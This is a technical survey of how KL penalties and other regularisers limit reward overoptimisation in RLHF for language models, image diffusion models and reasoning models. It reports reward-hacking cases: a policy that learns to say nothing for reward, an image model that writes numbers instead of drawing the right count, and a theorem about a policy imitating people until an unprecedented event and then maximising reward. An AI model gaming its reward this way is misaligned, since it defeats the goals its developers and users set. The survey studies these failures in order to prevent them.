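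Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under stricter assumptions, lowering β raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. The result requires that the error and the true quality be independent and both have light tails, and that quality have no upper limit. Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell instead. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because the features that fool a reward model also tend to make a reply worse.

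To see which case applies, they scored random token sequences and text from a chat model with two open reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then searched for high-reward text, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 points of average reward, which is very little for so much divergence. They could not search every possible text, and a reward from another source, such as profits from trading shares, might well be heavy-tailed.

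Exploiting a reward model can also create heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) attacked a reward model by optimising directly over tokens. A separate gold score rose sharply and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off under a Rényi penalty, which gives more weight to large increases in probability.

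### Penalising the probability ratio itself

The heavy-tailed policies are cheap because KL uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio itself:

E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

An unchanged policy has an average ratio of 1. The first heavy-tailed policy above has an average of about 100,000, and the second, whose KL divergence is very small, has an average of about 100 million.

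The average ratio also limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's replies. The average error on those replies is at most roughly the square root of the product of the average ratio and the mean squared error on the reference model's replies. If the mean squared error is 0.01 and the average ratio is 100, the average error is at most about 1 point.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible replies. In one version, the reference model gives a safe reply half the time, two rare replies 5% each and a useless reply 40%. Their true rewards are 0.5 for the safe reply, 1 for the first rare reply and 0 for the others. If the data contain neither rare reply, the reward model may confuse the two and give the 1 to the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies are:

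| | Safe reply | Wrongly favoured reply | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| KL penalty | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

The KL penalty would have done nearly as well with a better β, reaching 0.33 at β = 0.5, but it can fail badly if β is even slightly too small. With the KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply a reply's probability by up to e^(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. With both penalties, the limit is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

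Huang and colleagues build their penalty into DPO by replacing each log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the resulting policy is competitive with any policy that the data cover well, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the optimal policy and the implied rewards are bounded. This guarantee improves on what theory offers for KL, but it is useful only close to the reference model. The average ratio is never less than e^KL, so a policy 10 nats away has an average ratio of at least 22,000. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the bound on that policy's reward error is about 15 points.

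### When the reference model is itself a guess

Changing the divergence doesn't help if the reference model permits the wrong behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reference model only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose these people would never take some action, but the reference model has too little evidence to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. A policy that matches the reference model exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes an action they never would.

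They develop this into a theorem about an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. For each program that imitates people, there is another that imitates them until some unprecedented event and then maximises the reward. Both fit the data equally well until the event happens. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is 2^(−20) times the first's, so a policy that follows it diverges from the predictor by at most 20 ln 2, or about 14 nats. More training data doesn't change this calculation and only makes simple unprecedented events rarer, extremely slowly.

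The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build and an agent capable of finding a near-optimal policy. It is worrying only if near-maximal reward means bad behaviour, which the researchers think is plausible for very capable systems. They therefore tested a weaker claim, that a policy can switch to a simple behaviour that people would not show with a modest KL divergence.

In the test, a policy based on Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher talking to a student, and the original Mixtral played the student. A small classifier set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers had trouble tuning an ordinary penalty because it no longer restrained the policy once the policy had found a rewarding strategy. They instead built a network whose total divergence could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

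With 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student usually said nothing in return, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has fallen silent, further silence is easy to predict. In longer conversations with the same 20 nats, a larger share of the teacher's replies were empty. A low average divergence per token can therefore hide a complete change in behaviour. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

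Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious reference model, which would give each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible predictors assigns to it. If one of the predictors describes people's behaviour correctly, an action that people never take gets probability zero, and any policy with a finite divergence from the reference model must avoid it. When the predictors disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Nobody knows how to build this efficiently for a language model.

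### Correcting the reward

Another way to limit overoptimisation is to score replies more conservatively. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models score a reply at 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, the lowest score is −1.0, so the policy isn't rewarded for a reply that only two of them overrate. With best-of-n sampling, both methods eliminated overoptimisation. With PPO, they reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

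Ensembles need more computation, although *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* found that one network with three output layers achieved similar gold scores to three separate networks. A more basic problem is that models trained in similar ways can make the same mistakes, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes. Its remedy is to score each reply by the predicted probability that a person would prefer it to a reference reply. This probability lies between 0 and 1, so no rare reply can earn an enormous score.

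*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested whether a better reward model makes the penalty unnecessary. With an ordinary reward model, PPO did much better with the KL penalty than without it. With a reward model fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar replies, PPO did not need the penalty. This supports the view that the penalty compensates for faults in the reward model, and that a large divergence does no harm in itself.

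Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only comparisons of replies from their early models, and the other mixed such comparisons with comparisons of better replies, including some from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. People clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed dataset, so the benefit came from which replies were compared rather than from the number of comparisons.

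Gao and colleagues estimated the value of such updates from their formula. Dividing the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by b d log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 b d, but going from three to four adds only 0.29 b d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly found, in simulations with a gold model, that overoptimisation shrank from round to round and that the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

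In those simulations, restarting each new round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for improvement. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead found that resetting the reference model during training led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate. The paper's main method, which discourages updates towards regions where the reward objective changes steeply, outperformed a KL penalty in chat training and on mathematics problems.

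## First transfer to image diffusion models, 2023–2024

Image generators need fine-tuning for much the same reason as language models. Pretraining teaches them to imitate captioned pictures from the web, which isn't always what users want. In 2023, several groups began training them to score well with reward models built from people's judgements of images. Most of these generators were diffusion models, which don't build an image token by token or give an exact probability for a finished image. The KL penalty compares such probabilities, so researchers needed a substitute they could compute.

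### Denoising as a series of decisions

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a picture and have a network predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes some of it at each step until it reaches the finished image, x_0. Fifty steps are typical. At each step, the network computes a mean, μ, from the current noisy image x_t and the prompt c. Most samplers then draw the next image from a Gaussian distribution around that mean, with a fixed standard deviation σ_t:

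π(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = Normal( μ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² )

In a diffusion model, the probability density of a single denoising step is easy to compute, but that of the finished image is not. Infinitely many sequences of noisy images can lead to the same image, and computing its density would require integrating over all of them. Language models don't have this problem because a given text results from only one sequence of tokens, so its probability is the product of the token probabilities.

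Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem by treating each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next image. The only reward comes after the last step. Their algorithm, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), raises the probability of every step leading to a well-rewarded image, so it never needs the probability of the image itself.

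In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently developed the same approach with a KL penalty. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) credits these two papers and one by Lee and colleagues with first describing denoising as a decision process. Black and colleagues followed a derivation from slightly earlier work by Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee, who had rewarded a diffusion model for samples that a second network could not tell from real data.

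### A bound on the divergence between images

Users see only the finished image, so Fan and colleagues wanted to penalise the divergence between the new model's finished images and the pretrained model's. They could not compute this divergence directly, but they could compute an upper bound on it.

The divergence between whole paths, from pure noise to finished image, splits into two parts:

KL(paths) = KL(finished images) + average KL(paths leading to the same image)

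The second part can't be negative, so the divergence between finished images is at most the divergence between paths. The probability of a path is a product over its steps, so its log-ratio is a sum, as it is for the tokens of a text. Both models start from the same distribution of noise, which contributes nothing. This leaves

KL( π(x_0 | c) || π_ref(x_0 | c) ) ≤ Σ_t E[ KL( π(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) || π_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ) ]

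where the noisy images x_t come from the policy.

Each term on the right compares two Gaussians with the same σ. Their log-ratio at a point x is

( ‖x − μ_ref‖² − ‖x − μ‖² ) / 2σ²

Averaged over the policy's draws, the first square equals the second plus ‖μ − μ_ref‖², because the draws scatter around μ. The scatter cancels, and the KL divergence of the step is

‖μ − μ_ref‖² / 2σ²

If the means differ by a distance of 0.02 and σ is 0.1, the step adds 0.0004/0.02 = 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. Fifty such steps add 1 nat. Halving σ to 0.05 quadruples the divergence for the same difference in means, and with a sampler that adds no noise it would be infinite.

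The bound can be loose because it includes changes at intermediate steps that don't remain in the finished image. Suppose each step of a one-dimensional model only adds noise with σ = 0.1, and the policy shifts the value up by 0.02 at one step and down by 0.02 at the next. The final values have the same distribution as before, so their divergence is zero, but the penalty is 0.04 nats. A small sum therefore guarantees that the distribution of images has hardly changed, but a large sum can occur even when it has changed little. Figures in nats for images also can't be compared with those for text, where the sum over tokens is exact.

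The looseness of the bound need not distort the result of perfect training. The optimum under the path penalty is a tilted distribution in which the policy reaches each image by the same paths as the reference model, and there the bound is exact. Reaching this optimum generally requires changing the distribution of starting noise, which these methods leave fixed. Later researchers worked on the resulting bias.

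Fan and colleagues also simplified the gradient of the penalty. The full gradient has one part that pulls the two means together at the noisy images the policy currently produces, and another that discourages steps toward images where the two models will later differ. They kept only the first part because the second took a lot of computation and training worked well without it. This made the image penalty weaker in one respect than its formula suggests. Developers of language models include both effects when they subtract the whole log-ratio from the reward.

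### DPOK's experiments

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The reward came from ImageReward, a model trained on human assessments of images and their prompts. In the main experiments, they trained a separate policy for each of four prompts, which described a green rabbit (to test colour), a cat with a dog (composition), four wolves in a park (counting) and a dog on the moon (location). Each policy generated 20,000 images during training.

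They multiplied the reward by 10 and the penalty by 0.01, which is equivalent to a β of 0.001. With this β, 1,000 nats of path divergence cancel one point of reward.

For comparison, they also tried supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images from the original model, giving more weight to images with higher rewards. They added a penalty here too, based on forward KL because the images came from the original model, and tried two versions of it. One version added a constant to every reward, which makes the weights more even. With a constant of 2, images with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5 get weights of 2.5 and 3.5, so the second image counts 1.4 times as much as the first instead of three times. This did little for image quality. The other version penalised the squared difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and original networks. It worked better, so they used it in the main comparison.

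Supervised training and reinforcement learning both raised ImageReward scores, but reinforcement learning raised them more. Supervised training often produced over-saturated colours. On an aesthetic predictor, a network trained on people's ratings of images, it scored lower than reinforcement learning and sometimes lower than the original model. Eight people compared sets of images from the two methods, 160 images from each, and on average preferred those from reinforcement learning for both quality and faithfulness to the prompt.

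Both methods in these comparisons used a KL penalty, so the results don't show what the penalty contributed. Fan and colleagues tested its effect on one prompt, the green rabbit. Reinforcement learning could produce garish colours and unnatural shapes without the penalty, but achieved both a high reward and a high aesthetic score with it. In supervised training, the penalty also improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered the reward.

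They attribute the difference to which images each method uses to measure the penalty. Reinforcement learning uses images the policy is currently producing, while supervised training uses only a fixed set from the old model. If the policy begins to produce neon-green rabbits that the old model never drew, only reinforcement learning penalises them directly. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is 50 images per model from a single prompt, with aesthetic scores from an automatic predictor.

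They also trained on larger sets of prompts, with the penalty weight reduced to 0.001:

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, 104 MS-COCO prompts | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Aesthetic score, same prompts | 5.39 | 5.43 |
| ImageReward, 183 DrawBench prompts | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Aesthetic score, same prompts | 5.31 | 5.35 |

Image quality held up with the KL penalty ten times weaker than before. There was no run without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty preserved quality or made no difference.

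The prompt "Four roses" shows how much change the penalty allowed. The reference model tended to draw whiskey, because a brand has that name. After training, the model drew flowers, and the average reward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. With β at 0.001, the KL divergence would have to reach 1,640 nats for the penalty to cancel that gain. The change was an improvement, since the reference model had misread the prompt, but the penalty discourages departures from the reference model whether or not they are improvements.

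### DDPO without a penalty

Black and colleagues did without the KL penalty altogether. They kept PPO's clipping, with a range of only 0.0001 instead of the usual 0.2.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards. Two were based on file size after JPEG compression, one favoring small files and the other large ones. The third was an aesthetic predictor's score. For the fourth, a vision-language model described the image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The prompts for this reward put animals in unlikely situations, such as a dolphin riding a bike, which the original model never drew successfully. The model probably learned to draw it from easier prompts in the same set, because a prompt that never succeeds gives no useful reward by itself.

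Each reward also changed the style of the images. The policy removed backgrounds and smoothed what was left when rewarded for smaller files, and turned realistic pictures into artistic drawings when rewarded for a higher aesthetic score. The animals in unlikely situations became cartoons, although the reward didn't specify a style. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes are more often cartoons in the pretraining data, or that the vision-language model recognises cartoons more easily. If the first explanation is right, a KL penalty might not have helped much, since the reference model would also assign a higher probability to a cartoon dolphin on a bike than to a photograph of one.

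With longer training, the policy rewarded for large files lost all recognisable content and produced noise. Another policy, trained to draw a given number of animals, learned to write the number on the picture, because the vision-language model read the text instead of counting the animals. One image had the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

Their remedy was to look through the saved versions of each model and choose the last one before the images began to deteriorate. They cited Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty may be no better than stopping early. This works when a researcher can see the deterioration, but it would be harder if the images gradually lost variety or if the damage affected prompts that nobody was checking.

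Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with the published DPOK results, using the same four prompts and reward. After 20,000 images, DDPO scored higher throughout, including on the aesthetic score, which it had not been trained to increase. For the prompt about wolves, the aesthetic score began to fall before 25,000 images, so the lead might not have lasted.

This weakens the case that a penalty is necessary for image quality, but it isn't a controlled test. DDPO trained one model on all four prompts and used a learning rate 30 times as high as DPOK's. It also made about 300 updates, collecting 256 images before every four, whereas DPOK made 10,000. Any of these differences could matter more than the penalty.

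### Training through the reward model

Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a number from a black box. But most image reward models are neural networks, so developers can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, and trace that effect back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues reported in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) that DRaFT, their method for doing this, maximised an aesthetic score over 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning method DDPO.

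Faster optimisation also exploits the reward model's faults sooner. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that when the reward was backpropagated through all 50 denoising steps, the model collapsed within two passes through the training prompts, generating the same image whatever the prompt. The paper's method, AlignProp, has no KL penalty and instead backpropagates through a random number of steps, between 0 and 50, at each update.

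In 500 comparisons of image quality, people preferred AlignProp's images to the original model's 79% of the time and to DDPO's 82%. They also judged AlignProp's images more consistent with the prompt, by smaller margins. The random cut-off prevented the early collapse, but it doesn't measure or limit the distance from the original model. It also raised the reward to 3.30, compared with 2.91 when tracing through one step and 3.14 through ten. It is therefore better understood as an improvement to the optimiser than as a restraint. Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect reward can still lead to overoptimisation.

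DRaFT backpropagates the reward through only the last few denoising steps, often just one. Backpropagating through all of them made the gradients extremely large and gave worse results. During training, DRaFT's images improved at first and then became nearly identical. Clark and colleagues tried two ways to restore variety. Randomly disabling up to 95% of the reward model's units failed, and rewarding differences between images made them overly stylised or less attractive.

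The restraint they preferred comes after training. DRaFT also uses LoRA, so a layer's weights are W + BA, where W is the original matrix and BA is the learned addition. Multiplying the addition by a number α below one gives

W + αBA = (1 − α) W + α (W + BA)

This is the same weight averaging that Lin and colleagues found most effective against the alignment tax in language models. Developers can adjust α without retraining, and Clark and colleagues used 0.75 for their showcase model.

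They compared this scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained on one reward model, scored the images with another, and looked for the method that lowered the second score least for a given score on the first. Scaling did best. However, they tested only a limited KL penalty, computed at the last of the 50 denoising steps. The two reward models were also fine-tuned versions of the same network, so they may share mistakes. The comparison is a good reason to try scaling first, since it takes little compute, but it doesn't show how well a penalty on every step would have done.

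Clark and colleagues also noticed that a model trained on human preferences had lost some of its ability to draw simply. It sometimes produced detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing, because the reward model had favoured detail in general. Like Black and colleagues, they found that training on 45 animals also changed how the model drew other subjects. A penalty measured on animal prompts would not directly detect unwanted changes to those other subjects.

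### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation (DPO) to images in 2023. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, learns from human preferences between pairs of images. DPO needs the probability of each output under both the policy and the reference model, but neither probability is available for an image.

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* how Diffusion-DPO gets around this. Like DPOK, it first replaces the probability of the image with that of a whole denoising path. The loss then requires an average over the paths that could have led the model to a given image, but these paths are still impossible to sample. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image, as in pretraining, and treats the noisy images as if they lay on the model's own path.

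The remaining difficulty is that the average over steps lies inside the logarithm of the DPO loss. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, provides a way to move the average outside. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this gives an upper bound on the loss over whole paths. Training can then use one randomly chosen step at a time.

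After these changes, an image's score at step t depends on how well each model predicts the noise ε that the developers added:

s_t = ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_π(x_t, t)‖²

The score is positive if the policy's prediction is better than the reference model's. The loss for a preferred image and a rejected one is

loss = −log σ( k ( s_t(preferred) − s_t(rejected) ) )

Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, not a noise level, and k combines β, the number of steps and a weight for each step. Subtracting the reference model's error corrects for how hard each image is to denoise. For example, a crowded street may be harder than a clear sky for any model.

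Suppose the reference model's error is 0.50 on both images. The policy's error is 0.45 on the preferred image and 0.52 on the rejected one, so the scores are 0.05 and −0.02. With k = 20, the predicted probability that people prefer the first image is σ(1.4), or 80%. If the policy's errors were instead 0.55 and 0.70, the probability would rise to 95%, even though the policy had become worse at denoising both images. As in text DPO, the reference model sets the zero point of each score but does not directly prevent the policy from getting worse.

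The usual training data is Pick-a-Pic v2, which contains about 900,000 pairs of images that people have ranked, covering 58,000 prompts. Kang and colleagues compared the released Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the original using five automatic scorers. The fine-tuned version scored higher on 78% of the Pick-a-Pic test prompts under PickScore, a model of human preferences, but on only 57% under CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its text.

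When they trained the models themselves, Diffusion-DPO won 69% of comparisons with the original model, averaged over the five scorers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which has no reference model in its loss, won 77%. This shows that including a reference model doesn't automatically produce better images, although automatic scorers can share biases and people might not agree with them.

### Changes to the reference and the denoising path

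Later methods have mostly kept the comparison with a reference model and replaced the approximations around it. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that adding noise to a finished image poorly approximates the steps a model actually takes. They fine-tune one model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, and use these models' predictions as the targets at each step. A version that needs less compute instead uses the original model's predictions with a good prompt and with a deliberately degraded prompt. The loss still includes the comparison with the reference model's errors. They also still make the noisy images by adding noise to finished ones, so they replace only part of the approximation.

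*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) covers a related class of generators, which predict a velocity, or direction of travel, between noise and image. The method records each image's actual starting noise, so training can use points between that noise and the finished image. The score is again the difference between the policy's error and the reference model's, but the error is now in predicting velocity.

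*Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) argues that the reference model itself can interfere with training when it differs greatly from the preference data, a problem the paper calls reference mismatch. For example, if developers want watercolours from a model that has mostly learned photographs, keeping the new model close to the original may hold back the change they want. The paper's method removes the reference model from the loss.

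Kang and colleagues instead replaced the reference model with the current policy every 32 training steps, and the policy lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suggest that once the reference model begins to deteriorate, it no longer restrains the policy, and each then makes the other worse. This is some of the clearest evidence in image generation that a fixed reference model can preserve a basic ability.

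Their solution was to let the reference model move only until its estimated divergence from the pretrained model reached a threshold, and then freeze it. The estimate is the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a sample of preferred images. It can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence, so they take its absolute value. Combined with a different weighting of the denoising steps during training, this raised Diffusion-DPO's average win rate on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts from 69% to 79%. They also found that making the weights too small at some steps could again ruin the images, so the penalty has to remain strong enough at every step.

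## Reasoning models: new estimators and training without the penalty, 2024–2026

The KL penalty in language models changed most when developers began training the models to reason. A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. Much of its reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Many developers adopted an algorithm for this training that applies the KL penalty at a different point in the calculation and estimates it with a different formula, and together these changes altered what the penalty does.

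### Group rewards

PPO needs a second network to predict rewards, usually about as large as the policy. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek removed this network. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several replies to each question and compares each reply with the rest of its group. The advantage of reply i is

A_i = ( r_i − mean reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

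Every token in the reply gets this advantage. If one of four replies earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct reply gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

Under PPO, developers had subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. The DeepSeek researchers left the reward alone, to keep the advantages simple, and subtracted the penalty from the training objective, so that it became part of the loss. For each token the objective is

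min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β k3

where k3 is an estimate of the KL divergence at that token.

Subtracting the penalty from the rewards before the group comparison can stop β from controlling the penalty's strength. Suppose all four replies in a group are correct, each earning a reward of 1, and their KL penalties are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.02. The rewards become 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With β ten times smaller, the advantages would be exactly the same. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tested this placement on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, and training collapsed on all three.

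Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much the penalty matters on each question. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* shows that GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p, where p is the policy's success rate on the question. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. The penalty in the loss isn't rescaled, so with the same β it is about five times weaker relative to the reward at a success rate of 1% than at 50%.

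The DeepSeek researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a learned reward model, 64 replies per question and a β of 0.04. The model reached 51.7% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and improved on every benchmark they reported, including some unlike the training questions. They did not report a run without the penalty alongside these results, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. Researchers later adapted GRPO to image generators.

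### Three estimates of one divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence at a single position requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both models. Recent vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so most implementations use only the token that the policy actually sampled. Let d be that token's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, discussed three estimates that engineers now call k1, k2 and k3:

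k1 = d

k2 = d² / 2

k3 = e^(−d) − 1 + d

The log-ratio that Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from the reward is k1. It is correct on average, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it is very noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is.

The extra term in k3, e^(−d) − 1, reduces the noise without changing the average. Since e^(−d) is π_ref/π, its average over the policy's samples is the sum of π × π_ref/π, which is the sum of π_ref, or 1. The extra term therefore averages zero. It has the opposite sign to d, so it cancels much of the variation in k1. k3 can't be negative, because e^(−d) is always at least 1 − d.

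For small d, e^(−d) is close to 1 − d + d²/2. Substituting this into k3 leaves d²/2, which is k2. The k2 estimate is slightly wrong on average but accurate when the two models are similar.

| Log-ratio d | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (policy gives the token 1.65 times the reference's probability) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| −0.5 (policy gives it 0.61 times the reference's probability) | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.149 |

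k3 is attractive as a measurement because it is never negative, usually less noisy than k1, and correct on average for tokens sampled from the current policy. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that on tokens from any other source, the average does not estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

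Training uses the gradient of the penalty, not its value. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that an estimate of the penalty can be correct on average while its gradient still pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Changing the weights affects the average penalty in two ways. It changes the penalty on each token, and it changes how often the policy produces each token. If the penalty is in the loss, the software differentiates it on tokens already sampled, so the gradient leaves out the change in how often they occur. If the penalty is in the reward, reinforcement learning accounts for that change but treats each token's penalty as a fixed number.

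When k1 is used as a loss, the loss is log π − log π_ref. The reference model is fixed, so its term has zero gradient and does not pull the policy towards the reference model. The gradient of the other term averages to zero, so it only adds noise. k1 gives the correct gradient when it is used in the reward instead.

Differentiating k2 gives d times the gradient of log π, which averages to the true reverse-KL gradient even though k2's value is slightly off. Differentiating k3 gives, on average, the gradient of forward KL, KL(π_ref || π). (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse".)

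An example with two possible tokens shows the differences. Suppose the policy gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.5. The true reverse KL is 0.368 nats. Its gradient with respect to the first token's score, the number the model converts into a probability, is 0.198. A positive gradient means training lowers this token's probability towards 0.5.

| | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
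|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

In the loss, k3 gives 0.400, which is the forward-KL gradient (0.9 − 0.5). In the reward, k3 gives a negative gradient, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. For both k1 and k3, the loss and reward gradients add up to the correct 0.198, so using the same estimate in both places would also work.

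The error matters most when the two models' probabilities differ greatly. The true gradient weights each sampled token by d, while k3 in the loss weights it by 1 − e^(−d). If the policy makes a token 1,000 times as probable as the reference model does, the correct weight is 6.9, but k3's is just under 1. If the policy makes it a thousandth as probable, the correct weight is −6.9 and k3's is −999. So k3 does little to stop the policy from overusing text that the reference model would rarely write, which is the main purpose of reverse KL. It also corrects too strongly for tokens that the policy has made much less probable. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) replaced k3 with k2 in GRPO because of this bias.

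Putting k3 in the loss also changes the best possible policy. In simulations with 100 possible outputs, Tang and Munos found that training with k3 approached the optimum for forward KL, β π_ref / (Λ − r), rather than the tilted distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues also derived this formula. The result doesn't carry over exactly to text, because k3 compares the models token by token on replies sampled from the policy, whereas forward KL between whole replies would average over replies from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that k3 in the loss doesn't correspond to any existing divergence between whole sequences.

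They call this a bug. When k3 is used in the loss, its restraining effect comes entirely from the term e^(−d) − 1, which was meant only to reduce noise. Without that term, the estimate would still be correct on average, but the penalty would stop working.

### How much the choice matters

The error may have little visible effect when the penalty is weak and training is short. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH and found about the same trade-off between reward and divergence with k3 as with the correct gradient. The policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two directions of KL are nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence alone. The two models started far apart, and k3 made little progress while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

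Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β, which fits the negative gradient in the example. With k1 in the loss, training was sometimes unstable, especially for Llama. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

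Of these two, k1 in the reward gave better results. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not in the training data. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%). The better gradient seems to help, but these results don't show that it is especially good at protecting untrained abilities. For both stable combinations, smaller values of β gave higher scores.

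*What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, recommends putting k1 in the reward until software libraries correct k3. This advice needs qualifying, because Shah and colleagues computed advantages by subtracting the average reward of the other replies, without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. With that division, training with a KL penalty in the reward collapsed in the Qwen3 experiments. The guide also recommends that researchers report which estimator they used and where they put it, since a value of β means little without this information.

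DeepSeek's own correction keeps k3 in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies it by ρ, the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the sample:

corrected penalty = ρ k3

The ratio corrects for samples drawn from a slightly older policy. It also depends on the current weights, so differentiating it adds a term that the original gradient lacked, which accounts for changes in how often the policy produces each token. Take a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.1 and the current policy 0.001. With the original k3, the loss raises this token's log-probability with a weight of 99. For a fresh sample, the correction reduces that weight to log 100, or about 4.6. The DeepSeek researchers write that the oversized weights had produced noisy updates, which accumulated, degraded later samples and made training unstable.

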